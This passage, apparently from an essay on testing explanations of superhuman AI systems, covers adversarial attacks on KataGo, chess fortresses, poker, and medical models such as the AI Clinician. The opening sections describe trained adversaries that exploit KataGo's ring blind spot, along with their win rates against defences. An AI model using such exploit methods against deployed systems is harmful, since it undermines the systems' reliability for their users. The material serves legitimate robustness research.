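The adversary is a poor Go player. *Human games*, a collection of game records from the research group FAR.AI, includes two games in which a novice beat the adversary by 65.5 and 36.5 points. KataGo's superhuman results against ordinary opponents therefore did not indicate how well it judged these positions.

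People can also use the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player and one of the researchers, learned it from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports a separate series in which Pelrine won 14 of 15 games.

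Suppose that KataGo does not respond to the ring, and someone explains its move by saying "the large group is safe, so the stone is more useful elsewhere". A Go player objects that the opponent can capture the group. The explanation may well be faithful, and KataGo's search may support it at every depth we can run, but the player could still be right.

### Attempts to remove the blind spot

After the discovery, KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, which worked well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against KataGo and against two defences of their own. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other used a vision transformer, which can connect distant points on the board directly, in place of KataGo's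 type of network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

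The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work. The researchers used a different adversary against the later version, so the higher rate doesn't show that KataGo got worse.

All the attacks in the table capture a ring, but the rings differ in size and in the stones inside them. These differences don't matter to people, who can defend against all of the attacks. The networks seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. An adversary that exploited it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, but did less well against deeper search.

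Tseng and colleagues trained the vision transformer only through self-play, meaning on games it had played against itself, and it had the same blind spot as KataGo. This result matters most for checking explanations because it counts against a popular theory that KataGo's type of network caused the blind spot by looking at the board locally. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program whose opponent always shares its habits may never encounter the positions that would correct them.

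The newest KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to current versions. But they show that a blind spot can remain after researchers publish it and the developers train against it.

### How the network steers the search

Part of the reason search can repeat a network's mistake lies in how it decides what to examine. In the AlphaZero method, as Zahavy and colleagues set it out, the search follows the move with the highest value of

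Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the average value the search has found for the move, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of visits to that move. C controls how much the search explores. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

A move that the search has not yet tried has Q = 0 and n = 0, so its total is C × P × √N. Suppose that another move has an average value of 0.2 and has received nearly all the visits. The search will first try the neglected move when C × P × √N exceeds about 0.2, which happens after roughly

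N = (0.2 / (C × P))² visits.

If C is fixed at 1, the search takes about 400 visits to try a move that the network gives a 1% probability. It takes about 40,000 visits at 0.1% and 4 million at 0.01%. In practice, C grows slowly during the search, which shortens the longest delays. But a refutation may need several unlikely moves in a row, and each adds its own delay.

When the search does reach the critical position, the same network estimates its value. If the network considers the ring safe, the first visits to a line that attacks it will return good scores for KataGo, and the search will tend to explore that line little further. A longer search by the disputed program is therefore weak evidence when the dispute is about something its network misjudges. It is better evidence when the network has overlooked a short tactic, because the search will soon reach positions that are easy to evaluate.

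### Fortresses

Chess engines are known to handle fortresses poorly. These are positions in which the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side can't break. Monroe and Chalmers describe one from a game between Stockfish and Leela. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish evaluated the position as +7 (700 centipawns) in its favour. Its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw.

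Monroe and Chalmers put the chance of winning at +3 at over 99%, while the Lichess formula gives about 75%. The figures differ because these conversions depend on who is playing, but Stockfish was badly wrong by either one.

A likely reason is that the extra material stays on the board, so Stockfish still has more pieces in every position that a deeper search reaches. The score therefore stays high even when neither side is making progress, and checking whether it holds as depth increases would not reveal the problem. Playing out the predicted win would be a better test, because a real winning advantage should eventually lead to progress such as a capture, a promotion or a mating attack. A score that stays high for dozens of moves without any progress suggests a fortress.

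Playing out the game helps less with the ring in Go if KataGo plays both sides. KataGo trained by playing itself and didn't learn to attack rings, so it might miss the attack again.

Monroe and Chalmers's network judged the fortress correctly without any search. It gave a 76.3% probability to a draw and 92.8% to the only drawing move. They chose this example to show their network's strengths, so it doesn't establish that such networks are generally better at fortresses. Zahavy and colleagues note that some positions still confuse Leela as well, and that people can solve most of the puzzles that engines find hardest.

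### Finding independent evidence

A second engine is useful to the extent that it misjudges different positions from the first. Suppose that two engines each misjudge 2% of positions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same position 0.04% of the time. If the second engine is wrong half the time when the first is wrong, both will be wrong 1% of the time, or 25 times as often.

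To test whether a second engine shares the first one's errors, it would be better to collect positions that we know the first misjudges and count how many the second misjudges too than to measure how often they agree overall, because both are right about most positions. Even this test can miss a shared weakness. Human players beat two other Go programs by adapting the method that Wang and colleagues' adversary used against KataGo, so those programs shared KataGo's weakness. But without further training, the adversary itself won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against them, partly because it expected its opponents to move like KataGo.

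Small differences between programs can still help. Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of AlphaZero players that share one network but earn a reward for placing their pieces differently from each other. The team solved more puzzles than AlphaZero alone. Groups of players that differed only in the random starting point of their training also solved more puzzles than a single player. Under the most generous count, however, the team solves a puzzle if any player finds the answer, and only someone who already knows the answer can check that. In a real dispute, disagreement within the team would show that the position needs more work, but not who is right.

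An engine provides stronger evidence the more its design differs from AlphaZero's. Stockfish uses a different search method from AlphaZero and Leela, and the fortress shows that Stockfish and a Leela-style network can fail in different positions. Earlier versions of Stockfish also evaluated positions using features that human experts wrote by hand. Those versions are less likely to share AlphaZero's errors, but they may share the experts' errors. An engine used to test a dispute between experts and AlphaZero would ideally be independent of both.

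Training an opponent to find refutations takes more compute, but it can reveal weaknesses that nobody has thought to look for. KataGo had been in public use for years before Wang and colleagues' adversary exposed the ring weakness. Failing to find a refutation is much weaker evidence than finding one. The adversary from the last of the nine rounds of attack and defence still won 42% of its games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. After those rounds, a new adversary that had trained for less time won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Testing with that adversary alone could have suggested that KataGo was safe with enough search.

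An adversary's win also doesn't necessarily refute the explanation. If KataGo loses from a position it rated as winning, the position may have been bad, or KataGo may have misplayed a winning position. The loss refutes the prediction that KataGo will win, but to refute the claim that the position is winning, someone has to show that the best defence also fails, by having stronger or differently built players take over KataGo's side. Pelrine and others could run this test for the rings because they could see which defensive moves KataGo had missed.

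An exact oracle, such as an endgame database, avoids the problem, but only for lines that reach positions it covers. Once few enough pieces remain, an engine connected to the database can replace its estimate with the proved result.

For Qc1, agreement from Leela would add relatively little evidence, because Leela learned chess through the same kind of self-play as AlphaZero. Agreement from Stockfish would be stronger evidence, especially if White's advantage grew as the game continued. The hardest test would be to train one opponent to defend Black's position after Qc1 and another to make White's attack work after Rxh5. Press and Golubev's scores also come from a single engine for each game, Stockfish for chess and KataGo for Go. Some of their Go motifs concern which groups are in danger of capture, so it would be worth having another program or a strong player check the positions that contain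 rings.

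## Testing an explanation on outcomes it has not seen

A held-out outcome test compares an explanation's predictions with results that played no part in producing the explanation, such as who won a game or whether a patient survived. These results don't depend on any engine's judgement, which matters because two engines can share a mistake. Press and Golubev also tested explanations on held-out chess positions, but they used Stockfish to determine which positions were good.

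### The procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Write the explanation down, define its terms well enough for a stranger to apply them, and stop editing it.
2. Derive a prediction about a result that both sides accept as relevant, and ask the experts for their own prediction.
3. Choose a rule for finding cases where the two predictions differ.
4. Decide how many cases to collect and which results would count against each side.
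5. Collect results that neither side has seen, and score both predictions.

Writing the explanation down before seeing the outcomes stops people from changing it to fit them. The number of predictions also needs a limit, because someone who tests ten independent, worthless predictions at the usual 5% significance level has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one will appear to succeed.

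The third step is the easiest to neglect. If the explanation and the experts predict the same result, that result can't favour either of them. An unsound explanation can still score well on a large sample of ordinary cases, because its predictions match the experts' in nearly all of them.

The prediction also has to come from the explanation, not the policy, because the policy's results are mainly evidence that its moves are good. Someone who has only the written explanation should therefore make the prediction.

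### How many cases are enough

Suppose that an explanation based on AlphaZero's Qc1 describes a type of position in which White should regroup on the queenside. Grandmasters predict that White will win 30% of games after regrouping, and the explanation implies 45%. The number of games needed to tell these apart is roughly

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ is the experts' 30% and p₁ is the explanation's 45%. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that the test will wrongly reject the experts' rate about 5% of the time if they are right. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance that the test will reject the experts' rate if the true rate is 45%. The answer is about 77 games.

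The experts would expect about 23 wins in 77 games, and the explanation implies about 35. The possible results divide as follows.

| White's wins in 77 games | What the result suggests |
|---|---|
| 15 or fewer | Both predictions are too high |
| 16 to 26 | The explanation's 45% is too high, and the experts' 30% fits |
| 27 to 30 | Both predictions fit |
| 31 to 43 | The experts' 30% is too low, and the explanation's 45% fits |
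| 44 or more | Both predictions are too low |

A result near the edge of a row is weak evidence. A result of 31 wins would be enough to reject the experts' rate, but exactly 31 wins is only about four times as likely at a 45% win rate as at 30%. Exactly 35 wins is about 58 times as likely.

Testing smaller disagreements takes far more data. If the explanation implied 35% instead of 45%, the test would need about 675 games. The games also have to be reasonably independent. Seventy-seven games from a single position would mostly test the explanation on that position, but it is supposed to cover a whole type of position.

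### Two betting habits in poker

Poker has an outcome that nobody disputes, the money each player wins. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. A hand has up to four rounds of betting. Before the first round, two players make forced bets, the "small blind" and the larger "big blind".

Conventional poker wisdom warns against "limping" and "donk betting". Limping means entering a hand by matching the big blind instead of raising or folding. Donk betting means opening a round with a bet after ending the previous round by calling, or matching another player's bet. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers developed Pluribus with Facebook, most players avoid donk betting because they consider it weak.

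Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, without any data from human games. Early in training it sometimes limped, but it gradually stopped. Brown and Sandholm take this as confirmation that limping is a mistake for everyone except the player in the small blind, who has already paid half the price of calling. Experts also advise against donk betting, but Pluribus does it far more often than professionals do.

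To measure Pluribus's strength, Brown and Sandholm had it play 10,000 hands over 12 days against professionals, five at a time from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Luck has a large effect on poker results, so they used AIVAT, which estimates how much of each result was due to luck and subtracts it. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* puts this at about $480 per 100 hands.

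A one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.028, but a two-sided 95% interval would run from −1 to 97 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which just includes zero. In a separate experiment that strengthens the case, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Pluribus won by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15.

Winning overall doesn't show that any single habit helped, because the win rate combines the effects of every decision. Pluribus might have won by more if it had never made a donk bet. A direct test would be to train another version that can't make donk bets and compare the two versions' results. Training is cheap, since Pluribus's basic strategy took eight days on one server and cost about $144. The comparison would need many more hands than the match. If donk betting were worth five thousandths of a big blind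 per hand, and luck had the same effect as in the match, it would take about 2 million hands to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Pluribus's average speed of 20 seconds per hand, this would take one machine about 15 months, or a hundred machines about five days.

Even then, the result would depend on the opponents. Donk betting might work well against copies of Pluribus and badly against professionals, or the reverse.

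Pluribus's training provides some evidence about both habits, because it favours actions that have led to better results. But with more than two players, the training method is not guaranteed to find an ideal strategy. Pluribus also considers only a few bet sizes and treats some similar situations as identical. These reservations apply equally to limping and donk betting, though people may be inclined to raise them only about donk betting, where Pluribus contradicts the experts. The case against limping is stronger because players' own experience also supports it.

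### Why the doctors were right about asthma

In medicine, predictions can be accurate on held-out cases and still lead to dangerous decisions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known example from the mid-1990s, a project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home.

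Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, a network had an 86% chance of giving a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Another system in the project was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

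The pattern was real, though it made no sense to doctors, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma. They knew several ways to correct this, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned, so they decided not to use the networks on patients. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma, but in a form they could see and change.

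Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of model, with parts that people can inspect and edit, on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. It was the most accurate of the five methods they compared, and it again learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Testing on the held-out patients could not expose the problem, because they came from the same dataset and had received the same kind of care, so asthma went with a lower death rate among them too.

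"Asthma lowers risk" can be a predictive claim or a causal one. The predictive claim is about P(death | asthma), the share of asthmatic patients who die under the care doctors now give. A hospital deciding whether to send these patients home needs to know P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)), where "do" means that someone imposes the treatment. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die in intensive care, but 25% would die at home. About 11% of all patients in this dataset die, so a model trained on the records would correctly predict a below-average risk for asthmatic patients. If the hospital then treated them at home, their death rate would rise to 25%.

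The doctors could have accepted every prediction about the held-out patients. They disagreed with the model about what would happen to asthmatic patients at home, and the records contained few such patients. The doctors' expectations therefore differed from the model's predictions in almost none of the test's many cases.

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* notes that asthmatic patients do have a lower risk, but only with fast and aggressive treatment. So whether the model is right depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to predict what will happen under usual care, and the records show outcomes under that care.

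The newer model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of dying. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also receive earlier or more aggressive care, but they recommend investigating the patterns before removing them. This is sensible, because deleting every surprising pattern would also delete any real discoveries.

### Outcomes that exist only when a doctor acts

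Outcome data may also exist only for the cases in which a human expert chose to act, a problem known as selective labels. A model might rate a patient as likely to have a blocked artery while the doctor sees no reason to test for one. If the doctor sends the patient home without a test, there will be no result to show which of them was right.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found a way to judge some of these decisions. They studied 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested for a blocked coronary artery, the usual cause of a heart attack, in 2.9% of visits, and about 15% of those tests led to treatment. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a test would lead to treatment, using up to 16,405 pieces of information available when the patient arrived, and then applied it to patients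 who were not in the training data.

When doctors tested patients whom the model rated as low risk, we can check the model against the test results. Many of these tests were wasteful, as the model predicted. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, only 1% of tests led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that tests in the lowest-risk fifth cost about $1.35 million per year of life gained, far above the usual limit of $150,000.

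The opposite disagreement is harder to judge. Even in the group with the highest predicted risk, doctors tested only 38% of patients. If the model's predictions were right, testing all the untested high-risk patients would have produced about 2,700 positive results, which is implausible because it is ten times as many as the doctors actually found. The doctors often had a good reason to disagree with the model, because they could see how ill a patient looked and had the patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added ECGs to the model, its risk estimate fell for 97.5% of the patients who had one.

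To check whether doctors were also missing patients who needed a test, Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted deaths and serious heart problems in the 30 days after each visit, which can be observed without a test. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients and 15.6% in the untested group with the highest predicted risk. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk reaches 2%.

The doctors seem to have overlooked the risk in at least some of the high-risk patients who had received neither a test nor an ECG. Of these patients, 4.3% went on to die or have a serious heart problem. If the doctors had recognised the danger but decided that the patients were too frail for treatment, they would normally have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless.

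### Comparing shifts

High-risk patients may do badly after leaving without a test, but this doesn't prove that testing would have helped them. To study whether it would have, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts. Some emergency department teams test more readily than others, and at a given hour and day of the week, which team a patient gets is largely random. The comparison therefore resembles an experiment that randomly varies how likely each patient is to get a test.

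The researchers measured how often each shift tested its other patients, then compared patients' outcomes on high-testing and low-testing shifts. On average, more testing made no detectable difference to health. But high-risk patients who arrived during the highest-testing shifts were about a third less likely to die within a year, a difference of roughly 2.5 percentage points.

This conclusion assumes that patients were similar across shifts and that the shifts affected their health only through testing. The patients did have similar ages, incomes and risk factors, and their predicted risk differed very little. If the high-testing teams had given better care overall, low-risk patients should have benefited too, and the study found no sign of that.

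The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In one of the study's examples, a high-risk patient who arrived on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of a test on the shifts that tested most and 16.8% on those that tested least. That difference is about three extra tests per 100 patients, which could hardly prevent two or three deaths. In another of the study's estimates, the testing rate was 32.3% on the top quarter of shifts and 18.1% on average. This wider gap makes the effect more believable, though the effect is still large.

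The study also suggests that a doctor's disagreement deserves less weight when an explanation combines many weak signals from the patient's history. The model that best matched the doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. They are therefore probably better at judging an explanation that cites something they can see in the patient.

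### A sepsis policy judged from past records

Treating sepsis is more complicated than deciding on one test, because doctors have to keep adjusting both fluids given into a vein and vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy that recommends doses of both every four hours. It assigns each patient to one of 750 states based on measurements such as heart rate, and chooses among 25 combinations of doses. The researchers used hospital records to work out which choices would give patients the best chance of surviving for 90 days. On average, the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors had given.

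The AI Clinician's estimated value was much higher than the doctors'. But nobody had treated patients according to its advice, so the researchers had to estimate that value from patients whom doctors had treated using their own judgment.

A standard method for this is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles the policy's advice. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, set out the basic version. Each patient gets a weight

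w = the product, over all time steps, of π(a | s) / b(a | s),

where a is the treatment the patient received in state s, π is the probability that the new policy would choose it, and b is the probability that doctors would. The policy's estimated value is the average of w × R, where R is the outcome, for example +100 for survival and −100 for death.

A policy that always recommends one treatment in each state gives every other treatment a probability of zero. If the doctors depart from the policy even once during a patient's stay, that patient's weight falls to zero and the patient drops out of the calculation. If doctors had a 60% chance of matching the policy at each of 13 steps, independently, they would match it for the whole stay in only about 0.13% of patients (0.6¹³).

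Gottesman and colleagues found this problem was severe in practice. They trained a similar sepsis policy and evaluated it on 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 of them counted toward the result. Those 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician co-wrote the study.

The method can even favour a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, which ranked first in one of Gottesman and colleagues' comparisons. Only patients who received neither treatment match this policy, and they were less ill to begin with.

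In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the no-treatment policy had also scored higher than the doctors in most runs of the AI Clinician study. They argued that the method leaves difficult cases out of the AI Clinician's score. When a very ill patient dies after treatment that the AI Clinician would not have given, the death counts only against the doctors.

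Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, agreed that the no-treatment score was misleading. But they pointed out that the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give, so its own score could not have come from leaving patients untreated. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment.

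This is a good answer to the suggestion that the AI Clinician had merely learned to withhold treatment, but it doesn't show that the estimated value was accurate. A treatment that 5% of patients received is common enough to study at one time step, but very few patients would receive the recommended treatment at every step of a long stay.

Jeter and colleagues' other evidence was weaker. They built their own version of the AI Clinician, using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and described one patient for whom it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that a single patient and a different model could not show how the AI Clinician behaves. They also questioned using blood pressure to measure success, since treatments that improve such short-term measurements have sometimes reduced survival. The two sides had not agreed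 in advance on which outcome mattered.

The 2018 study also reported that patients were least likely to die when their doctors had given doses close to those the AI Clinician recommended. But Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to save lives.

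None of these tests checked the explanation of the AI Clinician's advice. To explain that advice, Komorowski's team trained another model to predict when the AI Clinician would give each drug, and listed the measurements that mattered most to its predictions. In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, they accept that such a list can't explain a recommendation for an individual patient. Even if the AI Clinician's doses saved lives, the list could still be a poor explanation of why it chose them.

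Newer studies have the same problem. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) presents another sepsis policy but omits estimates of this kind because they may fail to separate obviously good policies from obviously bad ones. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) scores its policy partly by how often it agrees with doctors, which can't show that the policy is better than they are. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) also uses past records to estimate how an AI system's recommendations compare with doctors' treatment, overall and by the complexity of the case. It then measures how often doctors who saw the system's advice chose the optimal treatment, defined as the one experts had rated highest. That is a reasonable way to study the influence of advice, but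 it assumes that the experts are right.

### A shortcut in cancer slides

Komorowski's team also tested the AI Clinician on a second database, from other hospitals. Testing a model on data from new sites can reveal that it relies on peculiarities of the sites that supplied its training data. A model that identifies cancer mutations illustrates the need for such tests.

Treatment for lung cancer depends partly on which genetic mutation drives the tumour. Pathologists can find cancer under a microscope, but they can't identify the mutation by eye, so they send samples for molecular tests. Two published studies had reported that neural networks could identify mutations from images of the tissue alone. If so, the networks had found visible signs that no expert knew about.

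The Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Explainable AI busts open black boxes* describes how Thomas Serre's group at Brown University tested this explanation. A network that recognises the mutation itself should be able to identify which cells have it, while one that relies on something else in the image may get the whole slide right but the individual cells wrong. The group used a laser to cut out small clusters of lung cancer cells and tested each cluster for mutations in the KRAS gene. This gave them a correct answer for each cluster, whereas earlier studies had only one for a whole slide.

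Their model often misclassified the clusters. On ordinary slides it was usually right, but it relied on signs of inflammation, which is only weakly related to the mutation and has many other causes. At a hospital where inflammation was common for other reasons, the same model could fail even if the mutations were the same. The experiment tested only the group's own model and one gene, so it casts doubt on the earlier results but doesn't prove that every such model relies on inflammation.

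The laser test was more informative than another set of ordinary slides would have been. A model that relied on inflammation would pass a test on ordinary slides if inflammation accompanied the mutation at the new hospital too. The clusters distinguished between the two possible reasons, as a nearby negative does in chess.

Testing an explanation on data from new hospitals can't reveal an error caused by a practice that all the hospitals share. If every hospital sends asthmatic patients with pneumonia to intensive care, asthma will appear to be protective everywhere. Similarly, doctors in most hospitals give larger doses to sicker patients, so a second sepsis database is likely to contain the same misleading pattern as the first.

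### Randomised trials

The most direct way to test a causal claim is to assign treatments at random. This takes more patients than checking a fixed prediction, because researchers have to estimate the rates in both groups. To detect a difference between rates of 30% and 45%, a trial needs about 163 patients in each group.

A rule for giving vasopressin shows how large such a trial might have to be. Doctors usually add vasopressin, a vasopressor, when the standard one, norepinephrine, isn't enough. *Optimal vasopressin initiation in septic shock* reports on a rule developed and tested on the records of 14,453 patients in 232 hospitals. The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting earlier and at lower doses of norepinephrine. Fewer patients died in hospital when their treatment followed the rule, but this is again an association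 in past records.

The rule's recommendation on vasopressin differs from the doctors' decision for at least 56% of patients. Suppose that 30% of these patients die under usual care, and that following the rule would reduce this to 27%. A trial of only these patients would need about 3,550 in each group. If the trial also included patients for whom the recommendation and the decision match, the average benefit would shrink to about 1.7 percentage points, and each group would need about 11,500.

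Trials of this kind are still rare. Reviewers who searched up to November 2025 for randomised trials of AI and other computerised decision aids in adult intensive care included only ten. A trial registration reproduced on the website Syfrah describes testing the AI Clinician in stages. In the first stage, off-duty doctors reviewed its recommendations for batches of patient data, with no effect on anyone's care. Such a review can catch dangerous advice, but it can't show whether patients would live longer if doctors followed the advice. The next stage is to run the system in real time at the bedside in four British intensive care units.

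A trial can also test an explanation without using the policy. One explanation of the AI Clinician's advice is that doctors generally give patients with sepsis too much fluid. If so, giving less fluid should save lives on average. The largest randomised trial of restricting fluids in early septic shock stopped early because it was unlikely to find a benefit, and it showed no reduction in deaths. This result is evidence against the explanation, but it is much weaker evidence about the AI Clinician, which might still be right about which patients need less fluid and which need more.

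## Teaching the explanation and measuring what the student gains

If an explanation contains real knowledge about a task, a student who learns it should do better on cases that weren't in the lesson. In a teaching study, researchers check this by testing students, giving them the explanation and testing them again on new cases. The students can even be the experts who rejected the explanation, because people can try out an explanation they doubt.

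A student's improvement is evidence that the explanation is sound, or close enough to the truth to be useful, but not that it is faithful. The student could learn something true about chess from a reason that had no influence on AlphaZero.

### Michie's criterion

The idea goes back to Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer who proposed three criteria for machine learning in 1988. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, describe them as follows:

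- A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data.
- A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbolic form, such as written rules.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches those rules to people, who then perform better than people who have studied only the data.

*Learning to Play* (2026) puts AlphaGo in the weak category. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that the ultra-strong criterion makes the value of an explanation an empirical question.

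To meet the ultra-strong criterion, students who are taught the explanation must outperform people who had the same examples but no explanation. This comparison is easy to overlook, but it is needed because students may do better after a lesson through practice or by working something out from the examples.

Muggleton and colleagues ran what they call the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. They invented a small branch of chemistry with a hidden rule about pairs of substances. The rule had the same structure as "grandparent", in which two people are related through a third. A program called Metagol worked out the rule from examples, but only one of 22 cognitive science students managed to do the same. The other 21 scored an average of 1.76 out of 7 on a test of the rule. After reading Metagol's version, they averaged 5.24 on a second test.

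Practice could explain some of this gain, but 21 other students who read the rule without first trying to find it averaged 4.33. The low starting score may exaggerate the benefit a little. Five of the seven questions asked whether a relation held, and guessing on those alone would have earned about 2.5 points, so many students were probably applying wrong rules of their own or not answering.

Muggleton and colleagues knew that the rule was correct, so their experiment shows that people can learn a sound explanation they couldn't have found themselves. In a dispute about a superhuman policy, we have to use the students' improvement to judge whether the explanation is sound. That is harder, because students can improve for other reasons.

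### Correct explanations that did harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measure the effect of an explanation as

E = C(explained) − C(alone),

where C(explained) is the average accuracy on new cases of people who studied the explanation, and C(alone) is the accuracy of people who studied only the examples. The explanation is beneficial if E is positive and harmful if it is negative.

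They tested this with the Island Game, which is noughts and crosses in disguise. The game has three islands with three territories each, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. They disguised the game because in earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, many adults already played well and the explanations had no consistent effect.

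A learning program produced the rules behind the explanations. To win in two moves, a player should create two "pairs" at once while leaving the opponent with none. A pair is two of the three territories needed to win, with the third empty. The opponent can block only one pair. The longer rule for winning in three moves requires the player to create exactly one pair, work out the position after the opponent blocks it, and check that the two-pair rule will then apply.

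Ai and colleagues split 58 people recruited online into two equal groups. Both groups saw the correct answers during training, but only one saw the explanations. The group that saw explanations did better on two-move wins (p = 0.028). On three-move wins, its performance fell after the explanations (p = 0.005). On one-move wins, the explanations made no clear difference.

The study tested three kinds of position, so a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.017. The harmful effect meets this threshold, but the beneficial one doesn't. However, the sample was small, and the analysis included only people with middling scores before the training.

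The three-move rule was correct, so the harm came from its complexity. Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window". If the rule is too complex, people remember only parts of it and apply them wrongly. If following the rule takes as much mental work as solving the problem directly, as with spotting a one-move win, it doesn't help.

Ratings of an explanation's quality don't measure how much it helps a student learn. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared three groups learning a strategy for choosing informative examples. One group learned alone, another read explanations generated with a language model, and the third read short explanations by experts. The generated explanations received higher ratings for quality, but only the experts' explanations helped, and only for learners who started with higher scores.

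### Teaching another network

Students can also be machines, which never get tired and can start again from the same point as often as needed. Schut and colleagues used a machine student to choose which of their concept vectors were worth showing to people. As described earlier, each vector came from comparing lines that AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected. The test has four steps:

1. Collect "prototypes", positions in which the chosen line scores at least as high on the concept as a rejected line at every step. Divide them into a training set and a test set.
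2. Find a student that doesn't know the concept. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that preferred the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of cases.
3. Train the student to match the final version's move probabilities on the training set.
4. Count how often the student and the teacher prefer the same move on the test set.

The training in step 3 reduces a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one position, it is the sum over all moves of

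π_t × ln(π_t / π_s),

where π_t is the probability the teacher gives to a move and π_s is the student's. Suppose that the teacher gives Qc1 70% and Rxh5 20%, the student gives them 20% and 70%, and they agree about everything else. The divergence is 0.7 × ln 3.5 − 0.2 × ln 3.5, or about 0.63. It falls to zero when the probabilities match.

The score in step 4 is

T = Σ 1[argmax π_s(x) = argmax π_t(x)],

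where the sum covers the test positions x, argmax picks the most probable move, and 1[...] equals 1 when the two moves are the same and 0 otherwise. Dividing T by the number of positions gives the rate of agreement.

As a control, Schut and colleagues trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead, and it learned much less about the concept. Training on prototypes also improved its play in random positions, but less than in positions involving the concept. Fifty rounds of training on a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play to reach. The selection removed 97.6% of the concepts.

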